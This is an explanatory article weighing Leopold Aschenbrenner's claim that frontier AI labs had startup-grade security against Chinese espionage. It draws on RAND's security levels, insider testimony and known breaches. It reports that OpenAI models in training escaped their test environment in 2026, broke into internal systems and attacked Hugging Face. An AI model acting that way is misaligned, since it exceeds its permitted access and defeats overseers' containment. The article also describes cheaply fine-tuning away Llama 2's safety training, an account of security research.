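# Claims that frontier AI labs have only startup-grade security against Chinese espionage

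## The 2024 essay and what it claimed

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of their value lies in their finished models and their unpublished know-how for building better ones. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that the American labs guarded this information about as well as an ordinary technology startup guards its code, that China's intelligence services could take it with little effort, and that only the government could fix this. His argument combines a description of the labs in 2024, a forecast and a policy recommendation, and any one of these could be right while the others are wrong.

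Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at nineteen as valedictorian, and joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over what it regarded as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) dates his 165-page essay, Situational Awareness, to 4 June. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a long interview with him the same day. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel introduces him as the founder of a new investment firm backed by Patrick and John Collison, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. Aschenbrenner was therefore both a recent insider and an investor betting on rapid AI progress.

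The essay argues more broadly that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at or above human level, could arrive by about 2027, and that the much stronger systems to follow would decide military power between states. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), found the essay useful overall but noted "lots of speculation and projection". Aschenbrenner's account of the labs' security does not depend on these forecasts, but the urgency of his warning does, because if AGI were thirty years off, weak security would be a commercial nuisance.

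### Weights and secrets

In the security chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", Aschenbrenner names two things to protect, model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together they make up the finished model, stored as one large file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model outside the company's monitoring and safety measures. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training models, preparing data, and getting more capability from the same computing power. He compares stealing the weights to getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos, and calls the algorithmic secrets the blueprints.

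He thought model weights would be a more valuable target than training methods in the long run. He most feared the theft of a model able to do AI research by itself, because China could put copies of it to work at once and wipe out any American lead. No such model existed in 2024, and he thought a stolen GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would have done little for China without the methods used to train it. He therefore put the deadline for securing weights some years away, but wanted the work to begin immediately because secure data centres take years to design and build.

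Aschenbrenner thought the secrets already needed protection, because he believed that the labs were working out how to get past the "data wall", the point at which they run short of text to train on, and that a method stolen in 2024 would stay useful in every later training run. He also thought the stakes had risen only recently, when the labs stopped publishing their research. Until a couple of years before, there had been little to steal because they published nearly everything, including the scaling laws that developers use to decide how large a model to train and on how much data.

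Patel asked why Chinese researchers would not find the breakthrough themselves if it fits on the back of a napkin. Aschenbrenner replied that the basic idea takes minutes to pass on but the details that make it work take longer, and that he expected China to acquire the engineering skill for very large training runs anyway. His evidence that withholding one idea can set a rival back years is a single historical case. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists mismeasured graphite the next year and, with no published result to check theirs against, wrongly turned to heavy water. Patel answered with the light bulb, which several people invented at about the same time.

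*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, draws the same distinction more carefully. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen method gives a "generative advantage", meaning it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The two also need different protection. A company can keep weights, which run to terabytes, on a few guarded servers, but a training method may exist simultaneously in code, documents, slides and several people's heads. The experts RAND consulted confirmed that some of the most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak through a chat at a party.

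### Five claims and their support

The chapter is a polemic, and Aschenbrenner moves quickly between things he may have seen, things he read and things he expects. Five claims in it are worth pulling apart:

1. Security at the leading labs in 2024 was about that of a startup.
2. Chinese intelligence could get in easily.
3. Key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.
4. The stolen secrets would be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power.
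5. Only government involvement could give adequate protection.

The startup comparison probably draws in part on what Aschenbrenner saw at OpenAI, which he had left about two months earlier. He describes thousands of people across the labs with access to the most important secrets, almost no background checks or separation between projects, sensitive material on easily hacked commercial web services, loose talk at San Francisco parties, and offices where a passer-by can look in through the window. But he doesn't tie any of these to a particular lab, date or incident, and he writes about all the labs although he had worked at only one. The document he cites is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in which, he says, the company admits to being at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Google is an odd example for a comparison with startups, and he thinks it probably has the best security of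 any AI lab because of its decades of investment in infrastructure. Readers have to infer that the other labs are worse, which is plausible.

To support his claim that China could easily gain access, Aschenbrenner cites the US indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google employee who had recently been charged with stealing AI files. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into Apple's Notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. This is solid evidence that an insider could get past Google's monitoring, but much weaker evidence about what an outside intelligence service could do, and Aschenbrenner does not say that one directed the theft. He also lists what states and others have done to harder targets, such as breaking into an iPhone using only its number, or sabotaging a nuclear programme whose computers had no connection to the internet. Anyone capable of that could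 presumably get into a young software company, but this is an inference from capability, without a known case. His account of Chinese recruiting is weaker evidence still, because it is hearsay. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone on Google's Gemini paper with offers of senior jobs. Such recruiting is not espionage, although it can transfer the same knowledge.

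In the chapter, Aschenbrenner also quotes the phrase "trivially easy" from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who went on to assume that China was downloading all the labs' research and code every night. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, reports that Andreessen was arguing publicly with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, over OpenAI's turn away from publishing its research. Andreessen declared that the government must nationalise the company, then explained that he did not want this and was mainly mocking the case for closed development. His remark is almost no evidence of how secure any lab's network is.

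In the interview, Patel asks how hard it would be to steal the labs' unpublished methods, and Aschenbrenner answers that it is "all extremely easy". About fifteen minutes later he says that the labs cannot resist even normal economic espionage, which is "really trivial" for China. This is roughly the view that Andreessen put more colourfully, but Aschenbrenner gives reasons for it and does not assume that the nightly downloads are already happening.

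Near the top of the chapter, Situational Awareness states without qualification that within one to two years "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party. Further down, Aschenbrenner makes a milder, conditional prediction that without better security the United States "may well" supply them irreversibly. Both are inferences from the two claims before them plus a guess about research, since the labs had to make the breakthroughs before anybody could steal them. The longer, two-year window closed in June 2026.

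The figure of 10 to 100 times comes from a short calculation. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three, each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having 10 times as much computing power, and a four-year lead to having 100 times as much. The range therefore assumes that American labs would be two to four years ahead if they kept their secrets. The yearly rate is based on past trends, and he thinks further gains would come on top of it. The length of the lead is his own judgement. In the interview he settles on two years, which gives the bottom of the range, and Patel doubts the lead would be even that long.

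Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could probably hold off ordinary economic espionage if they tried. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their methods secret for years even though an hour's conversation would be enough to reveal them. But he claims that once China makes the labs a top intelligence priority, they can be protected only with government help. He supports this with one public example, the Russian theft of Microsoft executives' emails, and the opinion of an unnamed security expert. The expert told him that China would still probably get the weights even after a crash programme by the companies, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance down to single digits. Readers cannot check who the expert was or what the estimate was based on. Aschenbrenner concedes that he has no security clearance and cannot properly say what the job would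 take, but he sketches a list of measures on a military model.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

"Startup security" has no technical definition, which makes the charge hard to test. For detail, Aschenbrenner refers readers to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which he calls the best public resource on the subject. The report sets out a scale that companies and outside reviewers can use to define "secure". It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to stop attackers in that class.

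| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; hacker groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial espionage organisations, disgruntled employees |
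| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the same powers | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The few most important operations of the most capable states |

The levels are cumulative. SL1 consists of reputable cloud servers, multifactor login, commercial security software and a basic training session for new staff, most of which a company can buy. RAND judges that it reliably protects against only "the most trivial attackers". At SL2 the company applies current best practice everywhere. It keeps weights on servers and off laptops, issues hardware security keys, brings in outside reviewers and pays strangers who report flaws.

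SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, illustrates the risk in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If fifty employees can read the weights and each has a 98 per cent chance of not stealing them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. At SL3 the company therefore reduces the number of people with access, requires those who still have it to work through software that hinders copying, runs an insider-threat programme, and adds a second, independent layer of defence.

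SL4 and SL5 are meant to protect against states, and their measures make work less convenient. At SL4, the company stops relying on ordinary software at critical points, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and occasionally tests the integrity of its staff. SL5 requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use, eight independent layers of defence, and protection equivalent to what the American government requires for its most closely held intelligence. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Aschenbrenner agrees with RAND on that narrow point.

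RAND's claims also get weaker at the higher security levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that one "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most top-priority operations. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in the lowest two levels but disagreed sharply about the highest two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a great power. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the record rules out the most optimistic view he heard, which was that standard industry practice will keep out the best state attackers.

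Chinese espionage falls into more than one row of the table. A firm that steals trade secrets for profit is in OC3. Nevo puts the state-sponsored groups that China and Russia send after commercial secrets in OC4, and the most capable states routinely run more than a hundred such operations a year. The "full force" of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, would be OC5. When Aschenbrenner says that the labs cannot resist normal economic espionage, he places them below SL4 and probably below SL3.

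### Where a startup would fall

Aschenbrenner never places a startup on this scale, but RAND comes close in a technical aside. To score how feasible each attack is, its researchers had to assume a victim, and chose "an average tech company with only ubiquitously available security mechanisms", which they equate with SL1. This was a working assumption, not a survey finding. Startups also vary, so one that skips multifactor login would fall short of SL1, while a careful one with a good security engineer might meet much of SL2. Still, SL1 is the best available reading of "random startup security".

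Two remarks in the chapter fit that reading. The first is that the labs can barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", people who run attack programs that others wrote. Nevo lists them under OC1, so taken literally the remark puts the labs at the bottom edge of SL1. The second is the DeepMind citation, where Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that he interpreted DeepMind's levels through the correspondence the company claims with RAND's five. If the two scales run in parallel, level 0 is SL1. The fit is only rough, because he puts protection against cybercriminals at about 1.5, where a strict match would give 2.

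A lab at SL2 in 2024 would have been better protected than the average technology company, so Aschenbrenner's startup comparison would have been unfair to it. It would still have been vulnerable to a bribed employee or a routine operation by a Chinese intelligence service, and that vulnerability is the part of his criticism that matters for espionage. The startup comparison would be false for a lab at SL3, but the claim that only government can stop a top-priority effort could still be true.

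RAND's 2024 security levels cover only model weights, but Aschenbrenner's urgent worry was the labs' secret methods. RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a model's design. The design is far smaller, more people need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate scale for methods, ISL1 to ISL5, only in July 2026. They note that a company might reasonably hold its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second. A good rating for weights therefore doesn't refute the claim that methods are leaking.

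## What insiders said about security at OpenAI and other labs

Aschenbrenner's startup comparison depends heavily on what he could observe as an OpenAI employee, and he says he raised the problem inside the company well before he wrote about it. This matters for his credibility, because a view he held while still employed there cannot be revenge for his dismissal. He gave his fullest account to Patel, who introduced him as a friend but asked whether there was more to the story.

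### From the memo to the dismissal

By his own account, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo in 2023 about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he calls a major security incident, which worried him enough that he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He did not tell Patel what the incident was. The interview transcript had linked to the wrong event, and a footnote retracts that link.

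Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy with him. He says the board had apparently been hassling them about security. HR then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He recalls an HR employee telling him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He concedes that he was probably not at his most diplomatic.

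The HR department may have had a legal concern. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, federal and California law prevents OpenAI from barring people because of their nationality. A memo about Chinese spying could easily raise questions about Chinese staff, though it is unclear whether this one did.

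OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He told Patel that it began with a chat with a lawyer that quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress, how secure AGI should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a staff letter against the board. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues, searched his digital records from his time at the company, and found what it called a leak.

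He says the leak was a brainstorming document on the preparedness, safety and security measures companies would need on the way to AGI. More than six months earlier, he had shared it from his OpenAI email account with three outside researchers for comment. He maintains that staff did this all the time, that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because the company had published a four-year planning horizon when it announced the Superalignment team.

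OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming during the investigation, because he had not at first remembered who received the document. It objected to his telling outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

### Two versions that nearly fit together

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times, in the story The Star reprinted, that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised as an employee and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, but did not specify which.

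Aschenbrenner told Patel that the memo was a major reason for his firing. When Patel asked him to be exact, he explained that OpenAI had given the earlier warning as "the reason this is a firing and not a warning", meaning that it had found a second offence and punished it more heavily because of the first. His claim was narrower than the headline of Transformer's article the next day, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, which makes the two sides look flatly opposed.

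OpenAI could accept nearly all of that and still say it did not fire him over his concerns, if it believes it warned him for bypassing his managers and not for what he wrote. Anyone in his position would naturally reply that this distinction matters little, since overseeing the company is the board's job. Patel similarly said he could see the argument about the chain of command but found it odd that HR would treat the board as an adversary.

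Neither version can be checked against documents, because no copy of the memo, the HR warning or any dismissal letter appears to be public. Only Aschenbrenner has described what OpenAI's representatives told him. He says a few dozen former colleagues have since called the firing insane, but they were presumably reacting to his version of it. He also says OpenAI promoted him a few months before firing him, but not whether this was before or after the warning. If the promotion came after the warning, the warning had not ruined his standing, and something later must have changed the company's view of him.

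OpenAI's account also has gaps. Bourgeois's statement doesn't mention a leak, and almost all public information about the document comes from the man OpenAI dismissed over it. If the document contained a real secret, the company would have an obvious reason not to identify it. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment in June 2024. Bourgeois's later statement disputes the cause of the dismissal, but not the existence of the memo, the incident or the warning.

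The reason OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner is weak evidence of how secure the company was, because the firing could have been fair or unfair whether or not his memo was right. In his favor, OpenAI acknowledges that he raised concerns while he worked there, and the Times reports the memo to the board as fact. The Times, which disclosed that it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, also reported that a breach in 2023 had made other employees afraid of foreign theft and doubtful about how seriously the company took security. He was probably not the only employee who was worried, but employees' worries don't establish how secure OpenAI was.

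### How Aschenbrenner could know what he claims

After telling Patel the story of the firing, he said that whenever he raised security, OpenAI's leaders assured him it was their number one priority. But when basic measures called for serious resources or trade-offs, he said, they invariably put something else first. He took part in these conversations, so this is first-hand testimony about how the company made decisions. It is the most useful thing he told Patel about security, though it would be stronger if he had named one measure that the leaders turned down.

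*Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, makes almost the same complaint about the leading labs in general. He writes that people there nod when someone brings up security, joke that "we'll all be in a bunker", and then put commercial interests first. Since he had worked at only one of these labs, he was probably describing OpenAI and assuming the others were similar. His experience is evidence about only that company, though the others may well have been similar, since they were hiring from the same pool and racing each other.

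His other claims vary a good deal in how he could have known them:

| Claim | Likely basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders promised to put security first and then did not | His own conversations with them | No example of a rejected measure |
| Labs have almost no background checks, access controls or separation between projects | What he saw at OpenAI | Extended to labs where he never worked |
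| Researchers talk about secrets at San Francisco parties | Probably his own experience, plus rumour | No party, speaker or secret named |
| Thousands of people across the labs can reach the most important secrets | His estimate | No count or source |
| ByteDance tried to recruit nearly everyone on the Gemini paper | What friends told him | Hearsay, and recruiting is legal |
| China downloads the labs' research every night | Andreessen's assumption | No evidence offered |

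Aschenbrenner was well placed to make the party claim. Elsewhere in the interview with Patel, he remarks that the AI world is so small that the same few people at the parties run the models at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He therefore had regular contact with employees of rival labs and could hear how freely they talked. But he writes only that articles and rumours are "purporting" to give details of the labs' methods, which leaves open how many are true. An intelligence service collecting party gossip would also have to work out what to believe.

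The recruiting story is hearsay, but it is unusually specific. It includes the grade offered (L8) and a promise that recruits would report directly to ByteDance's chief technology officer in America. Anyone who received such an email could confirm it. The chapter's more dramatic claim, that a Chinese lab could at any time hire away a researcher for $100 million with all the secrets in their head, is hypothetical, and the chapter contains no example of it happening.

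In Situational Awareness, Andreessen's remark about nightly downloads comes directly after the sentence comparing the labs to a random startup. Andreessen called it "my own assumption", but Aschenbrenner adds no comment, so a hurried reader could mistake Andreessen for a second witness. The remark's most concrete detail is bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, which Andreessen thought would work but did not say anyone had done.

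Aschenbrenner was sometimes more careful when speaking. He repeated to Patel an allegation that OpenAI's leaders had once planned to fund AGI by starting a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He said he had heard this from several people, that it was not from his time at OpenAI, and that he had not seen the memo in question. The claims in the security chapter would be much easier to assess if he had labelled them like this.

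### What other insiders have said

Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, was far better placed than Aschenbrenner to know the state of the company's defences. "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT," he told the Times in the story reprinted by The Star, and he said the company was working to understand the risks and deepen its resilience. He also defended hiring the best people from anywhere, while granting that this "comes with some risks". These statements describe effort, and a company at almost any of RAND's security levels could make them. A head of security can't be expected to list his company's weaknesses for a newspaper, so Knight's vagueness isn't evidence that Aschenbrenner was right.

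In the same story, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned it, and she called the longer-term danger "really speculative". Aschenbrenner thought much the same of GPT-4, but he wanted defences built early to protect later models. An executive who considers the longer-term danger speculative has less reason to pay for protection against a foreign state.

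Jeffrey Ladish helped build Anthropic's information security team and later directed Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do as attackers. He spoke to Filan (2024), in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, about five weeks before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared. One of his examples is Llama 1, which Meta let researchers download on request. Within a couple of weeks, someone had posted the weights publicly. Ladish thinks this was predictable once thousands of people had access, and that Meta probably expected it.

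The example gives some support to Aschenbrenner's complaint that thousands of people could reach the labs' secrets. But employees who leak risk their jobs and possibly prosecution, and their employer can monitor their computers. Meta had much less control over outside researchers who already had the file.

Ladish also has experimental evidence about what a thief could do with stolen weights. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and he and his colleagues tested whether they could undo that training in Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. They used a model without working safeguards to write answers to forbidden questions, then trained Llama 2 on those answers. Undoing the safety training cost no more than a few hundred dollars, and the model could still follow instructions. Other researchers published similar findings at about the same time. Ladish expects that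 a competitor that stole a model to catch up would be tempted to remove any safeguards that slowed it down. His result supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a thief could get around a lab's safety measures, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to steal the weights.

Joshua Saxe, who spent four years at Meta, finally as its technical lead for AI security, gave a more recent account to Schneider in *Cyber Apocalypse Now*. They spoke after OpenAI models in training had escaped their test environment in 2026, broken into the company's internal systems and then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Saxe says training teams work sixty-hour weeks under enormous pressure to release new models, and he compares their approach to security to that of a graduate computer science lab. He thinks well-known precautions, mainly tighter limits on what the models could reach and human monitoring of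 what they did, would have stopped the escapes. He says Anthropic and Meta, among others, had similar incidents.

This is close to what Aschenbrenner said in 2024, and it comes from someone at another company who has made a career in security. Saxe says he cannot speak directly to what happened inside the other labs. He is also describing models escaping, whereas Aschenbrenner was concerned with espionage. A lab that isn't watching its own models may well be slow to notice an intruder, but that is an inference, and it could be wrong if the team running a training experiment is much laxer than the team guarding the finished weights.

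### The estimate that spies are already inside

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Huamani, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. A month later, he was 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies were working at both companies, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). He apparently gave the figure on the PBD Podcast, an American talk show. The newspaper's summary also includes his view that China can hack American AI companies and steal their technology, but mentions no suspect or incident to support the figure.

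Someone could arrive at Coxon's figure of 90 per cent without any inside knowledge. If a company has 2,300 employees and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of working for Chinese intelligence, the chance of at least one spy is about 90 per cent (1 − 0.999^2,300). If the individual chance is one in ten thousand, the result falls to about 20 per cent. The answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody outside an intelligence service can measure. Coxon may have had better grounds for his figure, but if he didn't, it is an informed guess.

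A spy employed at a lab could also work in any department, from research to sales. How much they could steal would depend on how well the company separates its projects and limits access. So even if Coxon is right, his estimate is stronger evidence of China's interest in the labs than of the quality of their security.

### Motives and missing witnesses

Each of these people has interests. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner, and by the time he published he was starting an investment firm whose prospects depended on people trusting his judgement about AI. A dramatic essay was good advertising for the firm, although the claim that labs have poor security helped him less than the claim that AGI was close. But he told Patel that he had turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he did not want to sign the agreement that came with it, which is decent evidence that he was sincere.

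Coxon also gave up money by leaving two months before any of his equity vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. This answers the suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are marketing, but it has little bearing on his claim about spies, which would hardly have raised the valuation. Saxe left Meta to co-found a security company, Abundant Security, and may benefit if labs decide their security is poor. OpenAI and Knight had customers and a reputation to protect.

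The insiders who have not spoken may matter more than those who have. Patel suggested that a former employee who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement could not have given such an interview, and Aschenbrenner thought that was quite possibly right. Transformer reports that in the same week a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for better whistleblower protection and said that many of them feared retaliation. Security staff also have a reason to stay silent, because describing a weakness in public helps anyone who wants to exploit it. The public record therefore over-represents people who left unhappy and were willing to give up money to talk, and includes little from those who ran security.

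A fair reader might still take the first-hand part of Aschenbrenner's account seriously, because he complained while he was employed, OpenAI has not denied that he did, and Saxe independently describes the same pressure to put speed first. It is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders gave security less priority in 2023 and early 2024 than they claimed, but weak evidence about Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Aschenbrenner does not say that he ever saw a Chinese agent or intrusion at OpenAI.

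## Known breaches and thefts at AI labs

Four public cases bear directly on Aschenbrenner's claims. A hacker read OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying AI files, an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder in a conference room in 2026, and a security startup got into Anthropic's business systems the same year. No one is known to have taken a model's weights in any of these cases. In three of the four, the intruder sought or obtained what employees say and write to each other about their work.

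### The hacker in OpenAI's staff forum

Nearly everything public about the earliest case comes from a July 2024 New York Times story that The Star reprinted. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

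Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They did not disclose it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI. They believed the hacker was acting alone, with no known ties to any foreign state, so they did not treat the breach as a national security matter.

If the hacker was a private individual, as OpenAI's executives believed, the breach is decent evidence that OpenAI had startup-grade security. A capable individual is at most an OC2 attacker, the second of RAND's classes, and a company at RAND's security level 2 (SL2) should be able to stop one. But RAND's levels apply to model weights, and the hacker apparently didn't reach them. OpenAI may have protected its models fairly well but its internal chats badly. Hackers have also stolen internal chats from large, established companies,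 so the breach doesn't show that OpenAI's security was worse than average.

Forum posts are also likely to contain algorithmic secrets. The Times's sources did not say whether the stolen posts explained a working method or only hinted at what researchers were trying, and the difference matters a great deal to a rival. But the breach shows that someone could reach such material without accessing the guarded servers.

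The OpenAI breach is weaker evidence about China. OpenAI formed its view of the hacker without help from law enforcement, which could have compared the intruder's servers and tools with those in other cases. "No known ties" describes what the company had found by then. A private hacker can also sell to a government afterwards, though nobody has offered any evidence that this one did.

### Whether this was the incident behind the memo

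The Times reports that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the breach, and that he had alluded to the breach on a recent podcast, presumably his interview with Patel. In that interview he doesn't name the incident, but he says it happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo.

His employment dates make it unlikely that both accounts describe the same incident. If they did, he must have been at OpenAI and written the memo some weeks before the April 2023 meeting. He told Patel that when OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 he was "right before my cliff", the date when an employee's first shares vest. At most technology companies the cliff comes after one year, which would mean he started in spring 2023, no earlier than April. Patel also says he spent less than a year at the company and was a member of the original Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023.

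If those dates are right, he arrived around the time executives told staff about the breach, or a little later, so he is unlikely to have written a memo there several weeks earlier.

The simplest explanation is that Aschenbrenner meant a second incident, later in 2023, which nobody has publicly described. This is not proven, because he gave Patel no exact start date, his vesting cliff may not have been standard, and he was recalling "a few weeks later" about a year afterwards. The footnote that retracted the transcript's mistaken link does not identify the right incident.

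The Times would still be right about the order of events, because anything he sent the board later in 2023 came after the breach, but it may be wrong to say that he alluded to that breach.

A second incident would make his complaint stronger but harder to check, because OpenAI would have had two serious security failures within a year, one of them still secret. If the forum breach was the only incident, his memo came just before an event that seemed to support it, although the memo was about foreign theft and the hacker was apparently neither a spy nor able to reach the models. In both cases, the forum breach is evidence about OpenAI's security regardless of the memo.

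### Linwei Ding and monitoring at Google

In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets from Google, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors alleged that he moved confidential AI files to a personal account while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. They later added charges of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

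Aschenbrenner uses the case to show how easily someone can evade security even at Google. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, he writes that the trick with Apple Notes and PDFs was all it took to steal the code "without detection". In the indictment passage he then quotes, prosecutors made the weaker claim that the method helped Ding "evade immediate detection".

Monitoring can stop a theft while it is happening, or it can leave records that let investigators work out later what happened. Google's monitoring seems to have failed to stop the theft. It may have done better at keeping records, since prosecutors could describe which application Ding used, which laptop he used it on and where he sent the files. Good records help convict a thief and may deter the next one, but they do little for a company whose files are already in another country.

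Aschenbrenner adds that Ding got caught only because he did "a bunch of other stupid things", such as starting prominent companies in China. If so, a more discreet employee might have got away with it. But this explanation is Aschenbrenner's interpretation, as is his remark that the case was probably the tip of the iceberg. One successful theft is also not enough to judge how often the monitoring worked, because Google doesn't publish the attempts it stopped.

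He argues that if Google, the best-defended lab, missed this, the others would miss it too. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because Google has well over a hundred thousand employees to watch. A lab with a few thousand might notice odd behaviour sooner, though it would also have fewer people looking.

The case is also poor evidence for the startup comparison. RAND expects a company to control insider threats only at SL3, so a company could follow every ordinary best practice, be far ahead of a typical startup, and still lose files this way. Ding's copying suggests that Google was below SL3 in 2022 and 2023, at least for the files he could open. This supports the more important part of Aschenbrenner's criticism, because recruiting or planting an employee is a standard method of espionage.

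### The recorder behind the television

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and that its contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the room regularly hosts discussions of unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

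The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that in about late September, on or around the 28th, he planted a recorder in a room he had no authority to enter. They say he had used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the location of executives. They also allege that on 5 October, after staff had found the device, he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. Security staff found a similar recorder that day in an unattended bag with his wallet and ID. Some later reports say he planted the first device on 5 October, which conflicts with the Justice Department's date.

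Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Cedar News' *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that he is due to stand trial in January.

The alleged foreign connection is to Saudi Arabia, and none of the reported allegations involve China. Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI project. In May 2026 this person wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!", and Alfozan allegedly answered "100", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors also say that after his arrest the Saudi government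 initially paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and son, and that the consulate offered to help fund his release.

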